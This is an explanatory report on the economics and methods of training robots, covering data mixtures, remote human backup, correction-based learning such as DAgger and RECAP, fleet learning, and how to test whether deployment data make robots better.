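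Language models can also control robots directly, by writing programs. Fu tested 12 models on seven tasks. The models did worse than human programmers, and their success depended on the commands available. For example, they did better with a ready-made command for grasping an object than when they had to build the grasp from simpler steps. An improved set-up, with no training on the tasks, came close to the human programs on several of them and sometimes beat policies trained on robot data.

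A language model reduces the need for robot data because it can already work out that the milk goes in the fridge and that the door has to be open first. It helps much less with fast control. Zhu's design for a humanoid has a large model making about one decision a second, a policy choosing movements 20 to 50 times a second, and a balance controller working 500 to 1,000 times a second. A slipping glass can hit the floor before the large model makes its next decision. Engineers have to program or train the faster layers, and training them takes data from simulation, people or robots.

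Even a controller that often fails can collect data. If it succeeds half the time, the robot needs about two attempts for each success, and nobody has to steer it. If camera images show which attempts worked, language models could do some of the teleoperators' work by producing demonstrations for a smaller, faster policy to imitate.

### Choosing a mixture for the job

Zhu describes the data sources as a pyramid, with a large amount of web data at the bottom, synthetic data in the middle, and a small amount of expensive robot data at the top. Most developers will need data from each level, but the proportions depend on what makes the robot's job hard.

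| Job | What is hard | Main source of seed data | What the robot's own data must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | Finding a good grasp on many shapes | Simulation | Crumpled bags and other awkward surfaces |
| Moving rigid parts into containers | Recognising and placing parts exactly | Simulation and conventional programs | The real bins, lighting and parts |
| Plugging in connectors | The last millimetre and the force | The robot's own practice | Nearly everything |
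| Folding laundry | Soft material that changes shape | Wearable grippers or gloves | How cloth behaves in the robot's own hands |
| Tidying unfamiliar homes | Variety of rooms and objects | Head-camera video and borrowed models | Demonstrations of each chore |

Cost can settle the proportions. Suppose one hour from a cheap source replaces $w$ hours of teleoperation, and that it costs $c$ while teleoperation costs $126. The cheap source is the better buy as long as

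$$\frac{c}{w} < 126$$

Simulation at $3.50 an hour passes this test if 36 simulated hours can replace one hour of teleoperation. To estimate $w$, a developer can train one policy on robot demonstrations alone and another on fewer demonstrations plus simulation, then find how much simulation the second needs to succeed as often as the first on the physical robot. The developer should repeat the comparison as the mixture grows, because $w$ will fall. Once the robot has learned what simulation can teach about grasping a bag, another thousand simulated hours will replace almost no teleoperation.

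Whether video is worth buying also depends on how many tasks a company has. In Ma and colleagues' simulated tests, a robot trained on 5,000 hours of video did better with 5 demonstrations per task than a robot trained without video did with 50. If a demonstration takes a minute and a half, the video saves a little over an hour of teleoperation per task, worth about $140. At $10 an hour the video would cost $50,000, so a company would need around 350 such tasks to recover the money. A company with only one task would do better to use somebody else's model and spend its own money on the robot and the task.

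It should also hold back some of that money. The Allen Institute's researchers trained their policy entirely in simulation, but they expect that reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work, including its failures and people's corrections.

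## Running robots with human backup and learning from corrections

A developer can deploy a robot that is not reliable enough to work alone, as long as a person finishes whatever it cannot. The customer pays for completed work, and the developer pays the person, who may control the robot from another city while watching through its cameras. This lets the developer start selling sooner and collect corrections from real work.

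Some factory robots already work with people on call. Walden Robotics, which spun out of the Toyota Research Institute in January, describes robots that keep learning on the job and ask for help (*Data centers to factory floors*, Stevens, 2026). The robots have worked full production shifts since May, loading machines, gathering parts into kits and putting together subassemblies.

### How many robots one person can help

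Suppose a robot needs help ten times an hour and each intervention takes 30 seconds. That is five minutes of an operator's time per hour, so one operator could look after at most 12 such robots. At $30 an hour, an operator looking after 12 robots adds $2.50 to each robot's hourly cost.

Remote help changes the break-even calculation because the operator completes the job instead of leaving a failure for somebody to clean up. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that need help, $t$ the time per attempt, $d$ the length of an intervention, $w$ the operator's hourly wage and $U$ the share of paid time in which the operator is busy. As before, $v$ is the value of a completed job and $K$ is the robot's hourly cost, which continues while the robot waits for help. The developer at least breaks even when

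$$q \;\le\; \frac{v - Kt}{d\,(w/U + K)}$$

The parcel sorter from the earlier examples takes 12 seconds per attempt, earns 12 cents a parcel and costs $12 an hour. If its operators are busy half the time, it can need help with up to 13.3% of parcels and still break even. Its break-even success rate is 86.7%, compared with 92.9% when a worker has to spend two minutes on each dropped parcel. This lower target cuts the seed data needed from 49 hours to 14 if the slope of the learning curve is 0.5, and from 2,400 hours to about 200 if the slope is 0.25. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, because a remote operator cannot retrieve a parcel that has rolled out of the arm's reach.

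Customers also end up paying for the training data. Ten robots that each work 6,000 hours a year and need five minutes of help an hour would produce 5,000 hours of corrections a year, more than the 3,553 hours in the largest open collection of robot demonstrations.

However, these figures depend on the robot knowing when to ask for help. If a person has to watch one parcel sorter constantly to catch its mistakes, the developer loses $6 an hour even if the robot never fails. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* assumes, without measuring it, that one remote supervisor can watch three to five home robots, which would cost $6 to $10 per robot-hour whether or not anything went wrong.

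An operator also cannot serve 12 robots without delays, because robots sometimes need help at the same time. The table uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and interventions vary in length, averaging 30 seconds. The last column shows what the parcel sorter earns per hour after paying for the operator and the robot.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time the robot is working | Hourly profit per robot |
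|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 8 seconds | 90% | $13 |
| 8 | 58% | 26 seconds | 87% | $15 |
| 12 | 80% | 59 seconds | 80% | $14 |
| 16 | 94% | 2 minutes | 70% | $11 |

The best arrangement in this example is about eight robots per operator, which leaves the operator idle for more than 40% of the shift. If ten operators look after ten robots each, a robot waits about 40 seconds for help on average, but if all ten share the 100 robots, it waits about 3 seconds. A developer with five robots cannot get this benefit, so human backup is most expensive per robot when the fleet is small, which is also when the developer needs it most.

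Requests may also come in bursts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day on which up to 96 robots practised packing phones. Faults stopped robots 30 times, and once four robots stopped within two minutes because their host computers ran out of memory. A new type of packaging or a failed light could likewise cause problems for every robot at a site at once. In homes, demand probably peaks after dinner, and the developer would have to hire enough operators for the peak.

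Distance adds a further delay. The policy in the phone-packing experiment ran in a data centre connected to the robots by a fast dedicated line. Most of its replies still took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any time spent waiting for the computation. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 4 or 5 centimetres in that time. A remote operator who faces a similar lag has to move slowly, or choose where the robot should grasp and leave the movement to the robot, much as Waymo's remote staff advise its cars instead of steering them.

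Operators also fail. In the same study, six people each controlled a robot through 20 attempts at each of five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and plugging in a phone charger, and succeeded about 81% of the time. The rules were strict, with a pause of more than eight seconds counting as a failure on three tasks, but a person working through a robot's cameras and grippers may still not be able to rescue every job.

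### NEO and privacy at home

NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is a prominent attempt to sell a home robot with human backup. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes in late 2026. Buyers pay a $200 deposit, then either $20,000 or $499 a month. Operators will control the robot at first because it cannot yet work fully on its own. Its hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

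In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual reality headset. Earlier that month, Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)* listed it as available for pre-order. It is unclear whether any customer had received one by then.

The $499 monthly subscription would not pay for much remote control. At $30 an hour, it would cover less than 17 hours of an operator's time a month, or about 33 minutes a day. If NEO needed only five minutes of help an hour, the same money would cover more than six hours of chores a day. 1X may pay its operators less than $30 an hour, but it also has to recover the cost of the robot, and subscription payments take 40 months to add up to the purchase price.

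A remote operator sees what the robot's cameras see, which in a home can include bedrooms, medicines, letters and children. The developer also has a reason to keep the recordings, because they show where the robot fails. A similar dispute over delivery robots has already reached court. Neely (2026), in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras (Mashable)*, describes class actions by two Chicago residents against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. They allege that the robots scanned customers' faces and hands without consent and that the companies used the data to train AI. One suit also alleges that remote operators could watch in real time. Both companies deny the claims and say they collect data for navigation.

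Developers could blur faces, keep the robot out of certain rooms, or ask the owner to approve each remote session. These safeguards make the service less useful. If the owner has to approve every session, for example, nobody can help the robot while the owner is out, which is when a slow robot would be least annoying.

### Why small errors compound

Human backup can keep an unreliable robot working, but the developer's costs fall only if the robot learns to need less help. Recording more demonstrations is an inefficient way to teach it, because a policy that copies people drifts into situations that demonstrations rarely cover.

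A simple calculation shows how fast the errors can grow. Suppose a task takes $T$ decisions, and the policy gets a decision wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ when the situation resembles its training data. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions is then at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

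If the task takes 100 decisions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the robot makes about 37 wrong decisions on average, compared with one if it recovered after every error. Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number of errors, which helps explain why robots that are good at each step still struggle with long tasks.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It works as follows:

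1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

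Here $J$ is the expected total cost of doing the task, such as the number of wrong decisions, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best policy of its type on all the situations collected in $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong decision can cause if the expert takes over immediately. The last term is a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. The cost now grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If the expert can recover from any mistake with an extra cost of two wrong decisions, the policy in the example above makes about two extra errors, plus the constant, instead of 37.

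The guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable. When a robot drops a glass, nobody can undo the damage, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$.

### Taking over only when needed

The original DAgger method is awkward for robot arms because an expert has to specify the correct movement at thousands of separate moments without feeling the robot respond, while an unfinished policy stays in control. In a later version, HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), a person watches the robot, takes control when it seems about to fail, and hands control back afterwards. The policy learns from the person's movements.

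Other versions are designed to use less of the person's time. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, ThriftyDAgger limits the number of interventions and reserves them for situations that are unfamiliar or risky. Fleet-DAgger, from a paper Goldberg co-wrote, divides a few supervisors among many robots. A different method, DART, adds noise to the controls while people record demonstrations, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors.

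Corrections can improve a policy substantially. *SOP* (2026), a study from the robot maker AgiBot, started with a policy that succeeded about 57% of the time. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate to only 61.2%, but a three-hour session with corrections raised it to 80%. At the prices used earlier, the 80 hours would cost about $10,000. The session would cost about $500, excluding computing, even if it used four robots with an operator each.

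The researchers also compared policies pre-trained on an eighth, a half and all of a 160-hour dataset. Policies with more pre-training were better at both the start and the end of the session, so corrections did not make up for weak pre-training.

### RECAP

Operators are good at fixing obvious mistakes, but each correction interrupts the robot, and even experts do not correct it consistently. Operators also cannot easily teach the robot to work a little faster or more smoothly. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a method that learns from both corrections and the robot's uncorrected attempts. The method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

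An uncorrected attempt does not show the right movement, and a policy that simply copied it would learn to repeat its own mistakes. Labeling the whole attempt a "success" or "failure" gives little guidance, because a task can take several minutes and the error may come long before the failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement, also called *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine, possibly because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle.

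RECAP deals with this by training a second model, called a value function, to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The robot loses one point for each step, and a failed attempt loses many more at the end. If an attempt is going to succeed, the value $V$ of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. (The real model scales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.) The value function learns from all the attempts at the task so far, which a person has marked as successes or failures.

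The system then rates each movement by how much the value changed over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

This quantity is called the advantage, and $o_t$ is again what the robot observes at moment $t$. The researchers set $N$ to 50, which is one second. Suppose the value is −1,000, meaning the robot should finish in 20 seconds. If the value is −900 a second later, the robot has made two seconds' worth of progress in one, and the advantage is +50. If the robot fumbles and the value falls to −1,050, the advantage is −100. The bad grip on the portafilter would get a low advantage as soon as the value function predicted trouble, even though the failure came later.

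Finally, the policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. About 40% of the robot's own movements get the positive label, as does everything a person did during a correction. The policy learns what both kinds of movement look like, and when the robot is working, the input is always "positive". The researchers also tried two established reinforcement learning methods on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. One produced a slower policy, and neither did much better than the policy they had started with.

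The researchers start with a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the chosen task. The robot then works on the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who steps in. The researchers retrain the value function on all the data, relabel the movements, and train a new policy. They can repeat the cycle as often as they like.

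| Task | Requirement | Robot's own data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked in 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items an hour after two |
| Folding a T-shirt from a difficult starting position | Collar centred and facing up | 600 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | 97% success |
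| Assembling a cardboard box | Built, labelled and stacked in 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% success at both building and labelling; twice as many boxes an hour |
| Making a double espresso | Served in 200 seconds without a serious mistake | Attempts alone and with corrections | Over 90% success; more than twice as many an hour |
| Folding a button-up shirt, among the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry | Folded and stacked in 500 seconds | Attempts alone and with corrections | Under 90% success; more than twice as many an hour |

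The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before, and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used to pack chocolates. On the harder tasks, the failure rate fell by about half.

A success rate of about 90% is still too low for many jobs without human backup. But most of the box failures happened because the robot ran out of time, and an unfinished box is much easier to fix than a crushed one. The method also takes a lot of robot time and human work. If each attempt at a box takes up to ten minutes, one round of 960 attempts takes up to 160 robot-hours, and people have to judge every attempt, reset the scene and make the corrections.

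*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its own version of RECAP, with a single round of training, on policies that had already learned from corrections. Success at charging a phone rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four tasks, the changes were small enough to be chance, and success fell on two of them. So RECAP may not always help much, although more rounds of training might have worked better, as they did with the boxes.

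### Learning across a fleet

When several robots share one policy, each can benefit from corrections to the others. In *SOP*, each robot uploads an attempt as soon as it ends. A computer in a data centre continuously trains the policy on the new data and sends back an updated version, usually within a minute. The robot switches to it between attempts.

The researchers timed how long it took one, two and four robots to reach 80% success at restocking grocery shelves.

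| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 174 minutes | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 253 minutes | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 287 minutes | 92.5% |

*SOP* calls this speed-up approximately linear, which overstates it. Linear scaling would have taken 87 minutes with two robots and 43 with four. Four robots used 65% more robot time than one to reach the same level, and if each needed its own operator, the labour cost rose just as much. A developer might still accept that to finish in an hour instead of three. The team also used ten robots to train a single policy on shelves, laundry and cardboard boxes, and it reached 94% to 98% success on the three kinds of task.

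*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one policy shared by a fleet of sixteen two-armed robots. The policy covered eight tasks, including making tea and mixing cocktails, which take three to five minutes. It learned from the robots' own attempts and from occasional corrections, and reached an average success rate of 95%. Training typically took only a few hours of robot work.

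Adding robots does not always make corrections more effective. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gave each robot the same amount of time and varied the size of the fleet. In a task that involved screwing a stool together, the policy succeeded 63.3% of the time before any corrections and 1.7% of the time after corrections on one robot. With four or eight robots it succeeded 80% of the time, but with 16 it fell back to 63.3%.

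The researchers suspect that the single-robot policy adapted too closely to one machine's surroundings and one operator's habits, and that people could not supervise the larger fleets closely enough. *SOP* reported no such collapse with one robot, but it tested a different task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also ran all its tests on two robots that had supplied no training data, which is closer to what a developer faces when it ships a robot to a new customer.

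In the same study, the robots then learned from one another's successes instead of from corrections. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the failure. It finds the ten most similar stretches in the whole fleet's successful attempts, and the policy trains on those more often. People only mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Average success over five tasks rose from 81% to 97.3%, while people controlling the robots succeeded about 81% of the time.

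This method worked only with enough robots. The policy for packing phones started at 79.2% success:

| Robots in the fleet | Success at packing a phone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, training made the policy worse, possibly because a small fleet had too few successes that matched its failures. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety among robots or the amount of data mattered more. If the amount matters more, a developer with eight robots could run them for longer instead of adding robots.

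Above 16 robots, six times as much data cut the failure rate by a factor of eight. This implies a slope of about 1.2, compared with an average of 0.276 in the robot-learning experiments that Sartor and Thompson reviewed. The lower failure rate rests on only two failures in 120 trials, but even if the true rate were at the top of the 95% range, the slope would be about 0.45. Failures may therefore fall faster when training concentrates on a robot's current weaknesses than the curves for ordinary demonstrations suggest. However, the trials covered a single job with a fixed layout, and robots in varied homes might improve more slowly.

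The method still needs people. During the 96-robot run, about 24 attempts ended every minute, so if marking and resetting each one took a minute, the work would occupy 24 people. A working deployment in a parcel depot could need fewer because the next parcel arrives by itself, but a person or an automated system would still have to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

### What goes wrong

A policy that learns from its own attempts can learn to repeat its mistakes. The endoscopic robot described earlier stalled when it trained only on its own successes, and even a successful attempt can contain fumbles that the policy then copies. In the phone-packing task, success with 16 robots fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the researchers used all the fleet's successes equally instead of picking out the stretches that matched recent failures. The same can happen with RECAP if its value function wrongly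 scores a clumsy movement as progress, since the policy then learns to repeat that movement.

Operators are inconsistent, both with one another and from one attempt to the next. They are especially inconsistent just after a takeover, when they hesitate or jerk the controls while working out what the robot was doing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* therefore discards the start of each intervention. It also ignores the examples with the largest prediction errors in each round of training, after the researchers found that 5% to 10% of examples had unusually large errors. This risks discarding good corrections, since a rare but skilful recovery would also be hard to predict. RECAP takes the opposite risk by labelling every correction as good, even if the operator made things worse.

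A robot may ask for help too late or too often. Suppose the parcel sorter makes 300 attempts an hour and would fail 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good attempts would call the operator 23 or 24 times an hour, compared with 10 for a perfect detector. One person could then help at most five robots instead of 12, and one failure an hour would still get through. A more sensitive detector misses fewer failures but calls the operator more often. The right setting depends on how much damage a failure does, so a robot that handles glasses should ask much sooner than one that handles parcels. Late requests also make poor training data, because a recording that begins after the glass has slipped doesn't show how to hold it.

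Finally, an update can undo what the robot already knew. RECAP's box-assembling robot completed fewer boxes per hour after its first round of training, and only the second round raised its rate well above where it started. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) compared three ways of updating a policy while the robot worked. All three started with the same policy, trained on ten demonstrations, and had the same amount of time. On a task that involved picking up a banana, the researchers' method finished at 98% success and the other two at 72.2% and 52.2%.

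Updating the policy more often doesn't necessarily help. In the phone-packing task, the robots succeeded 86.7% of the time when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, compared with 75% when updates came every 100 steps and 80% when they came every 1,500.

Developers mostly protect old skills by continuing to train on old data. *SOP* gives every task equal weight in training and draws between 20% and 80% of each task's examples from the robots' latest work, with the rest from earlier demonstrations. RECAP restarts from the original pre-trained model in each round because the researchers found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting, but each round then has to teach the task again from a growing dataset. Both approaches have worked for a handful of tasks over hours or days. *SOP* lists as an open question how a fleet could keep adding skills without forgetting old ones,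 which a company would have to do to expand from one job to many.

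## Testing whether deployment data improve the robot

Most of the robots that learned from corrections did so in test rooms, where researchers could choose the objects and repeat the hard cases. A robot at a customer's site has to do whatever work comes up. It is less certain that this work improves the robot, and the companies that report improvement usually have a commercial interest in saying so.

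### Paxton's argument

Chris Paxton argues in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* that most deployments teach robots little. Useful work usually requires a success rate of 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach it is to constrain the job. A robot in a constrained job rarely meets anything new, so its data help little with the next job.

Constraining a job can mean changing how the robot does it. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a Siemens robot that packs bags. People shake each bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the package, but both movements were hard to demonstrate by teleoperation and hard for the policy to reproduce. The team developed a method that operators could repeat consistently, which made collecting data much faster and reduced errors. However, a robot that always packs bags the same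 way will learn little about other ways of handling them.

Paxton expects little transfer because a robot could encounter so many situations. Describing the position of a mobile robot with two arms takes 18 numbers, and each object adds six more. With ten possible values for each number, there are $10^{24}$ combinations with one object and $10^{78}$ with ten. Only a small part of that space matters, but a robot that does one job all day sees very little even of that part. It also encounters each failure only briefly, whereas somebody collecting data on purpose can vary the situation until the policy handles it.

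Paxton's example of slow progress is Xiaomi's nut-loading humanoid in a car factory, whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. According to Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, the first figure came from a three-hour run with a cycle time of 76 seconds, which works out to about 142 attempts and 14 failures. At the same speed, a robot with a 98% success rate fails about once an hour, so it produces useful failures only a fifth as often.

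The failure rate fell about fivefold. At the average slope for familiar tasks, that would take roughly 60 times as much data, so more recordings of the same station probably don't explain the whole gain. Xiaomi also released two new AI models at about the same time. It did not disclose how many attempts the 98% covers, what counted as an error or whether people helped. The robot evidently improved while it was working in the factory, but that work may not have been the cause.

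Xiaomi has also given its robots two new tasks, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding parts bins. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) puts both at 90%, about where the nut task stood in March. Experience with nuts may have helped the robots reach that level sooner, but Xiaomi's figures don't show whether it did.

Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse robot company Nomagic, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that robots can get from an impressive demonstration to 99.9% reliability only through deployment, because the rare cases that cause the last failures appear only in production. Nomagic runs learned models inside a conventional control system that catches their failures, so it can use a model on a customer's goods before the model is reliable.

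If ordinary software or a remote operator catches the failures, the developer doesn't have to constrain the job so tightly and the robot encounters more new situations, which weakens the first step of Paxton's argument. Paxton accepts that homes provide a steady supply of new situations, and that companies such as Weave Robotics and 1X can collect data there by controlling robots remotely, but he considers this a very difficult way to get the right data. Wulfmeier lists how well experience transfers between sites and types of robot as an open question. They disagree less about whether a robot can master one job through use than about how much that helps it with the next job.

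### Training with and without customers' data

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with a customer's data and once without. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes two such comparisons, written up by the customers who ran them.

Weave's robots fold laundry at businesses around San Francisco, and remote specialists step in when needed. Weave compared two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model. Both had the same design and went through supervised fine-tuning, but only one had Weave's data in its pre-training. That version needed 50% fewer interventions per load. It also had 42% fewer sequences of two or more missed grasps in a row.

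Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, ran the same kind of comparison and found that adding its data to pre-training raised the number of items packed per hour. Its chart includes 95% confidence intervals, but Ultra does not give the number of orders.

Weave gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of loads, which matters because interventions are few. If the count fell from 16 in one load to 8 in another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it fell from 48 to 24 over three loads for each version, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Either company may also have included demonstrations that its staff recorded for training, so it is unclear how much of the added data came from paid work.

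Both results are still better evidence than a rising success rate because, as far as the accounts show, the two versions differed only in their pre-training data. They also agree with more controlled experiments such as RECAP, which improved robots by training them on their own attempts.

The average score of the 16 robots that Wang and colleagues trained rose from 0.88 to 0.95 with about 60 hours of new data. Most of the gain came from the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The score on these tasks is an average over steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so it is not the share of jobs that the robot finished.

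Amazon ran a larger test on real work, though with a simpler kind of learning. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of robot arms that lift parcels from a pile. A small model, trained on about 395,000 earlier picks, predicts which pick is most likely to hold. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023) reports an experiment that divided some of the fleet's work among six groups, each with a different way of choosing picks. When the candidate grip points were chosen at random, ranking them with the learned model instead of hand-written rules raised the success rate from 90.57% to 93.10%, which cut failures by about a quarter.

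Amazon's researchers also ran into a version of Paxton's problem. The old rules made the robots grip parcels near the centre, so the records contained little information about gripping them elsewhere. The researchers built a second training set that included about 41,000 records of grips at random points. They also added extra failures, because successes far outnumbered them. Retraining on more recent data improved the model, but people had to decide what the robots should try and which records to keep.

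### The library robot

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether data from a working robot could also improve an AI model at a task the robot was not doing. The robot, Scanford, spent two weeks photographing shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text, read the books' titles and call numbers.

The library's catalogue lists which books belong in each section and in what order, which made it possible to label the pictures without human help. Software compared the model's reading of each picture with the catalogue and discarded the pictures where the two did not match well enough, leaving 5,019 of 8,232. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining pictures.

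The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on 71 pictures of ten shelves that they had labelled by hand and kept out of training. The original model read 23 of the pictures (32%) correctly, and the fine-tuned model read 51 (72%). Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on difficult text from outside the library, such as blurred or partly hidden words, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese.

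Most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data, and later pictures of shelves added little. This fits Paxton's view that a single job soon stops providing new information.

The data improved the robot's reading but not its movements, which followed a fixed program. People had to put it back on course 6 times in the first week and 20 times in the second, including 12 on one day when the shelves were unusually low. In 40 hours, the robot did work that would have taken a librarian an estimated 18.7 hours.

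Grannen and colleagues recommend jobs slightly beyond what the model can already do. The model has nothing to learn from an easy job, and a very hard one needs people to label the data and rescue the robot. Success should also be easy to check. *Physical AI* notes that much of the early large-scale data that robots collected on their own was of grasping, because a robot can tell by itself whether it is holding something. Few jobs have a ready-made way to check results, such as a library catalogue.

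### What the evidence supports

A company that advertises a data flywheel might mean that deploying its robots makes them better at the task they were deployed to do, at related tasks, or in general.

There is fairly good evidence that deployment data improve a robot at the task on which they were collected. Weave, Ultra, Amazon, and Wang and colleagues all found gains, using different robots and learning methods. The main weakness is that the developers or their partners ran all the tests. The size of the gain is uncertain, especially for a robot that already succeeds 99% of the time, because most tests started from a lower success rate.

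There is little evidence that deployment data improve a robot's performance on related tasks. The library robot's data helped a model read other difficult text, but reading transfers more easily than movement, because a blurred word looks much the same in any building. Nomagic plans to test whether its data help a robot adapt to a different gripper.

No published test shows that customers' data improve a robot's general ability. There is good evidence that varied data do, but it comes mostly from data that developers collected for the purpose. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot foundation models, reports that data from other robots and surroundings helped Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in unfamiliar homes more than data from the web did. Customers with very different buildings and jobs might supply the same variety. The published comparisons cover only each partner's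 own work, but Physical Intelligence could compare models trained with and without Weave's data on tasks unrelated to laundry.

### Judging a company's claim

An investor or buyer with access to the developer's training process should ask for the comparison that Weave and Ultra made between versions trained with and without deployment data. The developer should also train a third version, replacing the deployment data with the same number of hours of ordinary demonstrations. More data of almost any kind may help, so an improvement over the version without deployment data doesn't show that customers' data are especially valuable. If the third version does as well as the one trained on deployment data, an hour of deployment data is worth about what it costs to record an hour of demonstrations, or $126 at the teleoperation prices used earlier.

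All the versions should then be tested under the same conditions, which none of them saw in training. Google's researchers did something similar with robots that sorted waste in office buildings. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) describes nine fixed arrangements of misplaced rubbish, plus three containing objects that the robots had never handled. The final policy sorted 84% of objects correctly in the first nine. The researchers could repeat the same arrangements with each version of the policy, which would be impossible with the waste that office workers threw away.

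The test also has to be long enough. If the success rate rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of attempts needed with each version is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Improvement in success rate | Attempts with each version | Robot time at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
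| 80% to 90% | 200 | 3 hours |
| 90% to 95% | 430 | 7 hours |
| 98% to 99% | 2,300 | 39 hours |
| 99% to 99.5% | 4,700 | 78 hours |

A developer that runs 50 attempts after each monthly update can't tell whether a good robot is still getting better.

At customers' sites, the most useful measure is the number of interventions per hour, but only if the work stays equally hard. Suppose half of a depot's parcels in January are soft bags and the rest are boxes, and the robot needs help with 10% of bags and 2% of boxes, or 6% of parcels overall. By June the depot has moved most bags to another line, so they make up only a tenth of the parcels. The robot has become worse and needs help with 12% of bags and 3% of boxes, yet its overall rate has fallen by about a third, to 3.9%.

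The remedy is to measure each type of work separately and always combine the rates with the same weights. With January's mix of work, the June figure is 7.5%. Google saw the opposite effect. Its robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two periods when the pandemic kept offices quiet. The reduction fell to 39% when more people returned, because the bins were fuller and the rubbish more varied.

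Interventions per hour also fall if the robot works more slowly or operators wait longer before stepping in. A developer should therefore also report completed jobs per hour and a measure that doesn't depend on operators' patience, such as Weave's count of repeated missed grasps.

A developer can test whether experience transfers by running the current policy and an old one at a new customer's site on the first day, before either has learned from that site. Comparing the robot's performance at the newest site with its performance at the first is less reliable, because the newest site may be easier.

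Another test is whether each new customer takes less time to set up, and so costs less. Set-up time should include the hours engineers spend on site and recording demonstrations. If the tenth customer takes as much work as the first, the data are not helping the company expand. If it takes less, the engineers may just have become quicker at installing robots, so the first-day comparison is still worth running. Ultra says its robots start doing valuable work within hours, but a single figure doesn't show whether set-up has been getting faster.

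A buyer usually can't see how a model was trained, but it can ask the supplier to leave a few robots on the old version for a month while the rest get updates. This is a small version of Amazon's experiment. Because both groups face the same changes in the work, comparing them shows whether the updates help, though not whether deployment data are the reason.

### Misleading signs

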